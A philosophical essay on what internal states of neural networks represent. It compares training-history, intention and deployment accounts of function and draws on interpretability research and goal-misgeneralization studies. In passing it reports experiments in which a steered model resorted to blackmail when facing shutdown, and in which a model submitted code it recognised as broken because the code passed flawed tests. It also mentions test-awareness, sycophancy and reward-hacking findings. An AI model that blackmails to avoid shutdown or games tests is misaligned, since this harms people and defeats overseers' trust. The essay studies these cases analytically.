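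If the charge of circularity applies to the four steps above, it probably applies to the claim that later processing uses the state. The account would be circular if "use" meant treating the state as a sign of something. In the coin tester, use is only multiplication and addition. The output depends on sensor A because the tester multiplies A's reading by a, and we can describe all of the tester's training without saying what any state is about. The account still assumes that something connects the sensors to the output and adjusts the weights. Evolution similarly assumes organisms that reproduce, but it can still explain how some of them came to have hearts.

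The kind of representation Wu has in mind must stand for something, later processing must be sensitive to what it stands for, and its failures must count as failures within the system's own organization, not just in an outside observer's judgment. Wu contrasts this with statistical encoding, in which a state merely reflects regularities in the data. Ordinary training can produce statistical encodings, and Wu asks whether it can also produce anything more.

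The coin tester does not meet Wu's condition on failure. A separate program calculates the error during training, and once training ends, nothing in the tester registers that it has accepted a slug. But on the training-history account, accepting a slug is a mistake because of how the tester came to rely on its sensors, whether or not an observer judges it to be one. Similarly, a jammed fuel gauge is wrong about the fuel even though it does not register its own error. Wu allows that weaker kinds of representation may be legitimate in other contexts, so the objection does not show that the training-history account is circular about this simpler kind of content. To extend the account to systems that can recognise their own errors, a defender would also have to explain how training produces that ability.

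## Can intentions reach parts that no designer conceived?

On the training-history account, a state in Othello-GPT could be about a disc even if no researcher had ever found that state. The intention-based account seems to have trouble with such states, because engineers mostly do not know what the internal states of their networks do. It is hard to see how they could intend a state to do something if they have never thought about it.

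C. Hurshman pressed this objection in a 2024 paper called *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference on philosophy and psychology, Hurshman argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions that come from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. Step by step, the reasoning is roughly this:

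1. A component has an intention-derived function of doing F only if someone who designs, makes or uses the system intends the component to do F.
2. Nobody can intend a component to do F without some belief about it, such as that the system has, or will have, a component that can do F.
3. Engineers have no such beliefs about most components of an opaque network.
4. So most components of an opaque network have no intention-derived functions.

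The dispute is about a network's middle layers, not its input and output layers or the function of the whole system. The staff of a company that sells a chatbot know that it answers questions, and they intend it to. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, points out that people already take the numbers in the input and output layers to stand for particular things, such as someone's height in centimetres or points per game. These numbers can get their content from people, as the marks on a fuel gauge do.

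Premise 2 looks safe. An engineer may want every part of her network to do whatever helps, but that does not yet give any particular part a job. Duede gives some support for premise 3. Anyone with access to a network can read its weights and follow its arithmetic, but this does not reveal the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs, or how the weights carry out those rules. Duede concludes that nobody can directly evaluate whether or how the hidden units relate to things in the world. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns.

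The premise is less secure than it was. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that such percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

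Even complete knowledge of a model's parts would not make the simple version of the intention-based account work, because finding out what a neuron does is different from intending it to do that. It would be odd if a state began to be about something on the day a researcher discovered it. Later knowledge matters only when someone uses the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes techniques for monitoring a model's internal activity directly, motivated by the Anthropic team's worry that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. If a company relies on some pattern of activity as a sign that its model is concealing something, the pattern acquires, for that company, the function of indicating concealment. Only the few states that somebody monitors get content this way.

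### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies to Hurshman by rejecting premise 1. It starts with whole systems. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even if its engineers trained it only to predict the next token. Components then get their functions by a further rule:

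A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

The rule does not require anyone to have beliefs about the component. Suppose the chatbot has a state that occurs when a question is about Australia, and later layers use this state to choose among Australian cities. The company wants correct answers, and the state contributes to them by carrying the information that the question is about Australia. The state therefore has the function of carrying that information, even though nobody at the company knows the state exists. If a question about Austria triggers the state, it misrepresents the question, and the chatbot may tell the customer that Austria's capital is Canberra.

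The abstract supports the rule with an analogy to ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. But they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so by forming the plates, so the abstract counts this as the minerals' function. The 2017 study it cites, by Jackson and colleagues, attributes the minerals to low-temperature reactions between water and rock. The builders did not put them in by hand, just as engineers do not put in a network's features by hand.

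The analogy does weaken premise 1. It seems natural to say that the minerals are there to strengthen the concrete, even though nobody intended them to. The analogy also fits De Ridder's observation in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (2006) that artifacts have their functions partly because of their physical and chemical make-up. The Romans' purposes determined what the concrete was for, but how its ingredients could serve that purpose depended on its chemistry.

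But the example also fits the etiological theory. If builders kept using a recipe because earlier piers had lasted, the minerals have an etiological function, for the same reason that the shape of the well-balanced tool had one. The two theories differ only on the first pier, as they did on the first zipper. The first pier's minerals had a function at once on the deployment account, but not on the etiological theory. One might well agree that these minerals helped the pier to last and still hesitate to say that this was what they were for. The analogy shows that a part can have a function that no one believed it had, but not that the part's present contribution is what gives it that function.

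### Can a part fail to do what gives it its function?

The abstract sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI systems. The account should allow components to malfunction, allow them to misrepresent, and assign functions that are relevant to the explanations researchers want. According to the abstract, etiological functions satisfy the first two requirements, but only deployment functions satisfy all three.

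The argument for malfunction is that the whole system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning and has not merely taken on another causal role. But under the rule, a component has the function of doing F only if it contributes by doing F, and a state that no longer carries information about Australia does not contribute by carrying it. Taken literally, the rule implies that the state has lost its function, not that it is failing to perform it, which is the same difficulty that role functions have.

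We also can't tell from the norm for the whole system which part is at fault. When the chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Austria, it has failed at its job. The Australia state may have occurred when it should not have, or it may have correctly stayed inactive and a later layer went wrong. To decide between these, we need to know what each part was supposed to do, and we can't learn that from the system-level function alone.

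The word "characteristic" suggests a fix. The state occurs thousands of times a day and generally helps, so we can judge any one occurrence by what the state does when it helps. "When it helps" is better than "usually" because a fraud alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth having.

The deployment account needs an addition to handle lasting damage. Suppose a faulty memory chip corrupts the weights in one copy of the chatbot, and the Australia state never works in that copy again. We can still reasonably call the state defective by comparing it with the same state in undamaged copies, or in this copy last week. But neither comparison is about what the state contributes now, so the account must give up the simplest form of its rule, which relies on current contribution alone. The second comparison does appeal to the past, but to a period of deployment rather than training, so the deployment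 account remains distinct from the training-history account.

Intentions add to a plain role function mainly by settling which capacity of the whole system matters. The theory of role functions leaves that choice open, which is why the liver in Griffiths's example has the function of housing parasites. For the chatbot, the company's purpose settles the choice, so a state that helps it give wrong answers is not performing its function. This advantage, together with the repaired rule, makes misrepresentation possible.

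### Does every helpful effect count?

A part can contribute to an artifact's performance without carrying information. Suppose a coin tester's sensor reads slightly low, and a stray unit adds the same small amount to the output whatever coin drops in. The unit makes the tester more accurate, so it has a deployment function. But because its output never varies, it carries no information about the coins. The account can say that the unit has a function but no content, which seems right.

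Lucky contributions are harder for the rule to handle. A loose nut that happens to correct an engine's valve satisfies the rule as well as any other component does, and a similar accident could produce spurious content. Suppose a state in the chatbot responds to questions typed in capital letters and slightly favours Australian cities. For one week, the only people who type in capitals are schoolchildren doing a project on Australia. During that week the state carries the information that a question is about Australia, and this helps the chatbot answer correctly. It is hard to believe that this makes the state about Australia, or that the state begins to misrepresent when the next class starts a project on Peru.

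A defender can require the contribution to hold across a range of users and circumstances, which would exclude the schoolchildren and probably the nut. This amendment is sensible, but it needs to specify which circumstances to include. The obvious answer is those in which people deploy the system, but people deploy chatbots in many different circumstances.

Another problem is choosing how to describe what a part contributes. The Roman minerals strengthen a pier by growing, by forming plates and by stopping cracks. All three descriptions can be true at once, and we do not have to choose among them because minerals do not represent anything. We do have to choose for a representation, because different descriptions make different things count as errors. The Australia state may help by carrying information about the word "Australia" or about which country the customer means. If she types "Australia"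 by mistake when she means Austria, the state is correct if it represents the word but wrong if it represents the country she means.

The rule alone is not enough to choose between these contents. Shea's condition would help, since it selects the correlation that explains success without relying on a further one, and a defender of deployment functions can borrow it. If the company wants its customers to get the answers they are looking for, the explanation of success has to mention the country, but if someone uses the same model only to correct spelling, the word may be enough. The abstract opens with the question of whether a language model's activity represents things like grapefruits and governments or only words. On the training-history account, the answer depends on whether predicting text could have selected for anything beyond words. On the deployment account, a model that people use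 to answer questions about grapefruits can have states about grapefruits even if training rewarded only prediction.

### One set of weights, several uses

The same feature of the account makes content depend on who is using the model. Suppose a tutoring company and a pollster run identical copies of a language model. The company wants to know what is true, and the pollster wants to know what most people would say. The model has an internal state that registers the city people most often name as a given country's capital. For nearly every country, that city is the capital, so the state helps the tutoring company by carrying information about capitals, while it helps the pollster by carrying information about popular opinion.

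The company and the pollster now both ask their copies for the capital of Australia, and in each copy the state registers Sydney. The state misrepresents the capital in the company's copy but correctly represents what people think in the pollster's. These results don't contradict each other because the copies are different machines with different jobs, like two of Dennett's coin detectors in different countries.

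The case is harder when both users share a single copy. If the company sells its answers to the pollster, one occurrence of the state serves both, so the same event is an error about Australia and an accurate record of public opinion. A defender can accept this too, because content is supposed to help explain success and failure, and the answer "Sydney" is a failure for one user and a success for the other. We would then have to specify whose purposes we mean whenever we call a state wrong. But such content cannot explain why the model produced "Sydney", because the causes of that output are the same for both users.

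The definition is also generous about which agents count. Under this definition, anyone who designs, deploys or uses a system to do something gives it a deployment function, just as using a fork to scrape pans makes scraping pans one of its functions. A swindler who uses the chatbot to frighten pensioners gives it the function of frightening them, and its states acquire whatever contents help with that.

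If the tutoring company goes out of business on Friday and the pollster takes over its computers on Saturday, then on the deployment account some of the model's states change their content over the weekend, although none of its weights have changed. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case of a rat searching a maze for food. Detailed information about the texture of the walls is no use to it, but would become useful if the rat started looking for a good place to climb out. The rat itself changes in some way when its goal changes, however, whereas nothing in the computers is different on Saturday.

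The change of owner need not affect every state. The float in a fuel gauge contributes by following the level of the petrol, whether the person reading the dial wants to drive home or steal the petrol. Similarly, a state that registers that a question is about Australia helps both the tutoring company and the pollster. Many states in a general-purpose model are probably like this, and the deployment account can treat their contents as stable. But if a state makes the same contribution for nearly everyone, we can describe that contribution without mentioning any particular user, so it is less obvious that users' intentions determine the state's content.

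### How researchers label a feature

The abstract's strongest argument for deployment functions is that they fit the work of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models. The abstract cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for practical aims of this work, such as predicting failures and reducing harmful behaviour. The conclusion is that researchers want to know how components contribute to the tasks we use a model for now, whatever roles training may have stabilised.

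Researchers' recent statements partly support this claim. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges its methods by their performance on measurable tasks related to safety. But the claim is about the contents that researchers attribute to internal states, so how they arrive at those contents is better evidence than their general aims.

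Researchers often work with features, which are patterns of activity that may be spread over many of a network's units. They commonly find features by training a second network to break the first network's activity into such patterns. To label a feature, they can look at what causes it or at what it does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the corresponding principles of content "information" and "use", respectively.

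Researchers usually start by collecting the pieces of text that activate a feature most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Probes provide another kind of evidence. If a simple probe can detect a condition from the activity, the activity carries information about that condition in a form that is easy to extract. Baker and colleagues point out that the form matters. The signals leaving the retina already contain information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could extract it.

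To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene, as they did with Othello-GPT. They strengthen or suppress a feature, which they call steering, and see how the output changes. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to the word "green". The two had similar activating examples, and both directly promoted output tokens related to green. Suppressing Feature B changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing Feature A did nothing.

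To find out why, Goel and colleagues looked at which later features each one connected to. Feature A led mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the strings of digits that web pages use. Feature B led to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The researchers then asked for the hex value of green, and this time suppressing Feature A changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

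They tested the method on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a certain prompt, and the language model Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
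| Activating examples and promoted output tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was little better than guessing when it was based on activating examples alone. Downstream connections helped more than promoted tokens, though even the best score was far from 0. Anyone who labels features only by what activates them will often be wrong about what those features do.

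Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more direct method, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one set of numbers changes with another, and the lens averages many such tables from different positions in a text. Because some positions contribute mostly noise, their improved version sorts the model's activity into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

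Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. They train two copies of the model together. One turns a list of activations into a description, and the other rebuilds the activations from the description alone, which fails if the description leaves out too much. The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable to people or faithful to the model's computation, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The researchers checked such findings by independent methods. These checks matter because successful rebuilding shows that a description preserves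 information about the activations, not how the model uses that information.

None of these methods requires knowing how the model came to be as it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their tool could successfully investigate a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. To this extent, the abstract is right that labelling a feature is ahistorical.

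But the methods do not require knowledge of anyone's purposes either. Goel and colleagues chose a prompt and looked at what each feature did, without asking whether customers wanted the model for naming colours or for designing web pages. Researchers label features without checking a list of customers, and in the example of the tutoring company they would keep their labels after the pollster moved in. The experiments directly measure a feature's role in producing some output that interests the researcher. That is a role function, and it becomes a deployment function only if people also want that output from the model.

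Goel and colleagues studied several features related to desperation, using a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. Their downstream connections suggest that the feature that led to blackmail concerned experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others concerned only discussing it.

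Findings like this are supposed to make deployment functions relevant, because they could help people predict and prevent harmful behaviour. But nobody deploys Haiku to blackmail people, so the feature's part in the blackmail does not contribute to any deployment function and cannot give the feature content under the rule. If the experiment counted as using the model to produce blackmail, the model would have been doing what it was for, and there would have been no misbehaviour to explain.

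A defender could better answer that the feature may help the model write convincingly about desperate characters, which people do want, and may get its content from that function. Blackmail would then be a harmful effect of a state with an innocent function. This is quite possible, but it is a hypothesis about what the feature does elsewhere, and the researchers did not have to confirm it before they interpreted the feature.

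### Where training history comes in

Interpretability researchers ask historical questions, though usually not when they are choosing a label. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team needs to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and to anticipate how training will shape future models. Present evidence may be enough to establish what the model was "thinking" at the time, which is part of finding a root cause. But explaining why the model has the tendency at all may require looking at its training, and a description of how people use the model now won't provide that explanation. One aim that the abstract takes from interpretability research is building better models, and it helps to know what produced the present ones.

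Training can also explain why a feature or neuron responds to a puzzling mixture of things. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated things together because they do not interfere with one another. After following neurons as they develop, Cammarata now thinks this explanation is mostly wrong and that most of the apparent mixtures come from growth into neighbouring territory.

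His example is a neuron in a language model that at first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's development shows how one response led to the other, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think they were unrelated. Cammarata found something similar when he retrained an old image model, InceptionV1, and followed the neurons that were hardest to understand. He presents the general claim as a working hypothesis, but if it is even roughly right, researchers can use training history to find a unifying explanation for a confusing list of activating examples.

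This history does not necessarily constitute the neuron's content, since a stage of training might cause the neuron's present responses without fixing what they are about. The growth from "diy" to "do it yourself" supports the training-history account only if it persisted because it improved the network's predictions. That is likely, since training adjusted the network only to improve its predictions, but observing the change does not by itself show why it persisted.

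Content may depend on history even though the labelling methods don't examine it. A shopkeeper checks a banknote by its watermark and feel, although what makes it genuine is that the central bank issued it. Those features are good evidence because they normally go with the right history. Activating examples and steering experiments might likewise be evidence of content, whether content depends on training or on use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* notes that content can depend on correlations in the environment where a system learned, according to teleological theories, or on correlations in its current environment, according to informational theories. Researchers who collect activating examples from this month's conversations are measuring current correlations. As long as those conversations resemble the training data, both kinds of theory will usually support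 the same label.

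## What does a state represent when intention and training disagree?

The intention-based and training-history accounts usually assign the same content to a state as long as the system receives the kind of inputs it was trained on. A small change to the coin tester that learned from two cues lets us tell the accounts apart, because they then assign different contents to the same state.

As before, sensor A responds to heaviness and sensor B to shine, each reading +1 or −1, and the output is a·A + b·B. The engineers want the output to indicate heaviness, so they again set the correct verdict equal to A. But now every heavy coin in training is shiny and every light one is dull, so B always equals A. This makes shine a proxy for heaviness, a feature that was correlated with the intended target during training but may not be later.

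Suppose the weights start at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. For a heavy, shiny coin the output is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. Since A and B are equal, the loss changes at the same rate, −0.6, with either weight. With the same learning rate of 0.5, one update gives

new a = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

new b = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The output is now exactly right for every training coin, so the error is zero and the weights stop changing. Then a customer drops in a heavy coin that has tarnished. A is 1, B is −1, and the output is

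0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

The tester rejects the coin. On the intention-based account, its output state misrepresents A, because the engineers meant that state to indicate heaviness and the tester has registered a heavy coin as light.

### What training never separated

The training-history account does not give the opposite verdict, that the state learned to track shine and correctly represents the coin as dull. The output follows shine whenever the two cues conflict, but not because of training. Training raised both weights by exactly 0.3, and b is larger only because it started 0.2 ahead. If the weights had started at 0.3 and 0.1, the same update would have produced 0.6 and 0.4, and the output for the tarnished coin would have been +0.2. An etiological function has to explain why the state is as it is, and indicating shine *rather than* heaviness does not explain how this tester came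 to have its weights.

Several contents fit the training equally well, because each would have made every output on the training coins correct once the error reached zero.

| What a positive output might mean (a negative one means the opposite) | Verdict on the tarnished coin |
|---|---|
| The coin is heavy | False |
| The coin is shiny | True |
| The coin is both heavy and shiny | True |
| The coin is heavy or shiny | False |

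A defender of the training-history account could accept that the content is indeterminate. Dennett would be comfortable with this, since he thinks there is no exact moment at which his zoo frogs' states stop being about flies. But then the account doesn't settle what a state represents in the kind of case where people most want an answer.

She could instead follow Neander and ask what the state responds to. It responds to both cues, and somewhat more to shine. But the extra response to shine comes from the starting weights, so this answer depends on something other than selection.

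A better option is to look at where the labels came from. The training program computed each correct verdict from heaviness, which suggests that the state represents heaviness. Shea's condition on content supports the same conclusion, because the output's correlation with heaviness explains the low error by itself, whereas its correlation with shine explains it only if we add that shiny coins were heavy. If so, the training-history account agrees with the intention-based account that the state is wrong about the tarnished coin.

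The two accounts can still disagree. Suppose a technician had connected the labels to sensor B by mistake. Every number in the training run would have been the same, and so would the engineers' intentions. But by the reasoning just given, the training-history account would now make the state about shine, and its verdict on the tarnished coin would be true. This version of the account therefore makes the state's content depend on a connection that never made any difference to the corrections.

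The problem also arises outside toy examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when people train a system to be honest by having an evaluator judge its answers, the system may learn to simulate the evaluator instead, even if every evaluation during training is correct. "This is true" and "the evaluator will approve of this" then coincide, just as heaviness and shine do.

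A few exceptions in the training data can make a large difference. Suppose that two coins in every hundred are heavy and dull or light and shiny, and that the weights start at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Each expected update closes 2 per cent of the gap between the output for a tarnished coin and the correct value of 1, so that output becomes positive at the tenth update. From then on, a is greater than b because heaviness predicted the verdict on coins where shine did not. The training history therefore gives a definite reason to say that the state is about heaviness.

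### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

The coin tester's labels were what the engineers wanted, and the only problem was that its examples were too uniform. Intention and training can also disagree because the training objective rewards something the engineers do not want. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an early case that involved no neural network.

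Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally get the timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, and he hoped to do without them. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches and used a genetic algorithm to set the connections. The algorithm tested a batch of circuits, recombined the settings of those with the best scores, and tested the results.

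Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so a score that counted only oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. The rest of the score depended on how close the frequency was to the target and how steady it stayed over 20 samples taken in two milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, accurate to within 1 per cent. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The radio signals were steady enough for two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

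Layzell intended the circuits to oscillate and did not have an aerial in mind. Picking up radio signals does not help a circuit to be an oscillator, so the tracks do not acquire that function even under the more generous rule for deployment functions. But the algorithm kept these circuits because picking up the signals raised their scores, so on the etiological theory that was the tracks' function. If someone switches off the computers, the circuit fails to perform a function its history gave it, but nothing new has gone wrong by the standard of Layzell's intentions, because the circuit was never an oscillator.

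It is less clear that the accounts disagree about content here. Bird and Layzell call the circuit a novel sensor, and the voltage in the tracks did carry information about the computers' signals. But the circuit scored well because it passed on a fairly steady signal, not because anything in it was accurate about the computers. It may have used their signals without representing them, much as a sail uses the wind.

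Gordon Pask's electrochemical "ear" of 1958, which Bird and Layzell also discuss, is a better candidate for having content. Metal threads grew between electrodes in a dish of solution, and Pask rewarded useful behaviour with extra current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The reward depended on responding differently to the two tones, so it could favour a structure because it carried information about them, but this was also exactly the information Pask wanted.

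### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a case much closer to the coin tester. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and in training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

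When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. Counting coins alone could miss the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

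Reaching the coin and reaching the end coincided in every training level. "Reaching the end" is also ambiguous, since the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to keep moving right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

The network consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the wall, at a point the actor ran past.

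The engineers wanted the critic to estimate future reward, and training corrected its estimates against the reward that followed. So on both accounts, a high estimate at a bare wall is false. The actor is harder to judge. If its engineers meant the state that steers it to indicate where the coin is, the state misrepresents the coin's position, but if training selected the state for indicating the rightward direction, it is accurate. However, moving right earned a reward only because the coin was there, so a defender of the training-history account could again argue that the state is about the coin.

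More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere, including places where it had never encountered one.

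### Three diagnoses of a failure

People often say of such cases that the system "learned the wrong thing". This could mean any of the following, which the tarnished coin illustrates:

- **A correct representation of the wrong thing.** The output state is about shine, and it correctly registers that the coin is dull. The engineers needed a state about heaviness.
- **A false representation of the right thing.** The output state is about heaviness, and it wrongly registers that the coin is light.
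- **A correct representation put to a bad use.** Sensor A correctly registers that the coin is heavy, but the output relies more on sensor B.

Describing the output as right about shine conflicts with describing it as wrong about heaviness, because the two descriptions give the same state different contents. The claim about sensor A is about a different state, so it is compatible with either description. A system can therefore have more than one of these faults at once.

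Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is a fairly pure case of bad use. The agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It seems to have had no trouble recognising keys, but it kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use.

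X-ray classifiers raise the same questions with more at stake. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, a classifier can therefore learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a model asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the main concepts the model used was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

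A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax may rely on the chest drains used to treat it, and so give a low score to a patient whose pneumothorax is untreated. Her doctor would say that the classifier was wrong about her lung. An internal state that responds to drains may still be correct, since she has no drain. But the output is a different state, which training corrected to match the diagnosis. If the training images included some untreated patients, the disease and the drain did not always occur together in training. The output is then false about her lung whether its content comes from the designers' intentions or from its training history.

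### What evidence would distinguish them?

An obvious test is to present inputs on which the cues conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for game-playing agents. It compares levels where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour with levels where they require the same behaviour, and scores the agents on both goals. If an agent scores badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, incompetence alone does not explain the low score.

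This test can't settle every question about content. The tester will reject the tarnished coin whether its state represents shine correctly or heaviness incorrectly. The pattern of errors helps somewhat. If the tester also misjudged many shiny coins because its scale was unreliable, it would look like a poor detector of heaviness. If it went wrong only when shine and heaviness conflicted, it would look more like a good detector of shine. But a frog snaps at pellets just as regularly, and philosophers still disagree about whether the frog is mistaken. To go further, we need to know whether any training examples separated the cues and how the weights changed in response.

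Examining the tester's inner workings doesn't remove this need. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) imagines a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. It argues that a goal depends partly on the environment, so a probe that measures only internal states may be unable to identify it.

Internal evidence is much better at revealing when a system represents something correctly but uses it badly. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph in a set with ten categories. The digit matched the category in about 127 of every 128 photographs in the skewed training data and was random in the clean data. ResNet-18, a standard image network, misclassified 4.3 per cent of clean test images after clean training and 25.3 per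 cent after skewed training.

The researchers also trained a version of the second network whose last layer learned from clean images while all the earlier layers learned from skewed ones, and about three-quarters of the extra error disappeared. The last layer can only work with what the earlier layers pass on, so they must still have carried a good deal of information about the objects, which the original last layer had failed to use. So we can't conclude from the extra error that the network had learned to represent digits instead of objects. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the shortcut is spread across the network rather than confined to the last layer, with the early layers mostly picking up the misleading cue and the later ones mostly losing useful cues.

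Deleting a feature can show whether the network uses it if the damage is specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the deletion's effect on the output the feature supposedly controls with its effect on everything else. If the two effects are about equal, the deletion has just done general damage.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, combined several of these methods to follow a language model as it learned a proxy. They rewarded the model for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests, and kept a complete set to check whether the programs worked. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 per cent, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent.

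At various points in training, the researchers showed the model the same set of bad programs, which all passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 per cent of them as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14 per cent, and the share it acknowledged were wrong had risen from 11 to 74 per cent. Yet by then it was submitting such programs far more often. The early model seems to have had false representations of whether the programs worked, while the late model seems to have had correct ones and misused them.

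Another reading of the early stage is that the flawed reward had already shaped the state behind the model's judgement of "correct". The state might then have accurately represented that the tests would accept the program, rather than that the program worked. This is possible, but the model had presumably learned about working programs from ordinary text long before it encountered these tests, so the flawed reward was only the latest part of the state's history.

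By late in training, the two contents had become distinct inside the model. Beigi and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it assessed a program. From this activity they could predict how highly judges would rate its assessments of whether the program worked and whether the tests would accept it. The predictions scored 0.86 and 0.90 respectively, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then removed these two patterns of activity, along with a third for reasoning about how to exploit the difference between working and passing the tests. The rate at which the model submitted bad programs fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary coding problems hardly changed. This shows that the model was using the three patterns collectively, but it doesn't show what each contributed.

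Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, may be a similar case. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated opinion changed a model's preferred answer only in its late layers. When the researchers replaced a Llama model's activity at one of these layers with its activity on the same question without the opinion, sycophancy dropped by 36 per cent. This suggests that the model had the information it needed and that the opinion overrode it. But the internal states also diverged after the override, so the last layers may have contained a false representation as well.

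*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a moving agent's internal map of its surroundings and judges its moves against that map instead of the real layout. If a bad move would have been sensible had the map been accurate, the likely fault is a false representation. If the map is accurate and the move is still bad, the fault is in the agent's goal or its planning.

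### Why the diagnosis matters for repair

If the coin tester's output tracks shine because the cues always occurred together in training, the engineers should add tarnished coins to the training set. If sensor A is faulty, they should repair it, because no choice of training coins will make it accurate. If both sensors work but the output relies on the wrong one, they may only need to change two weights.

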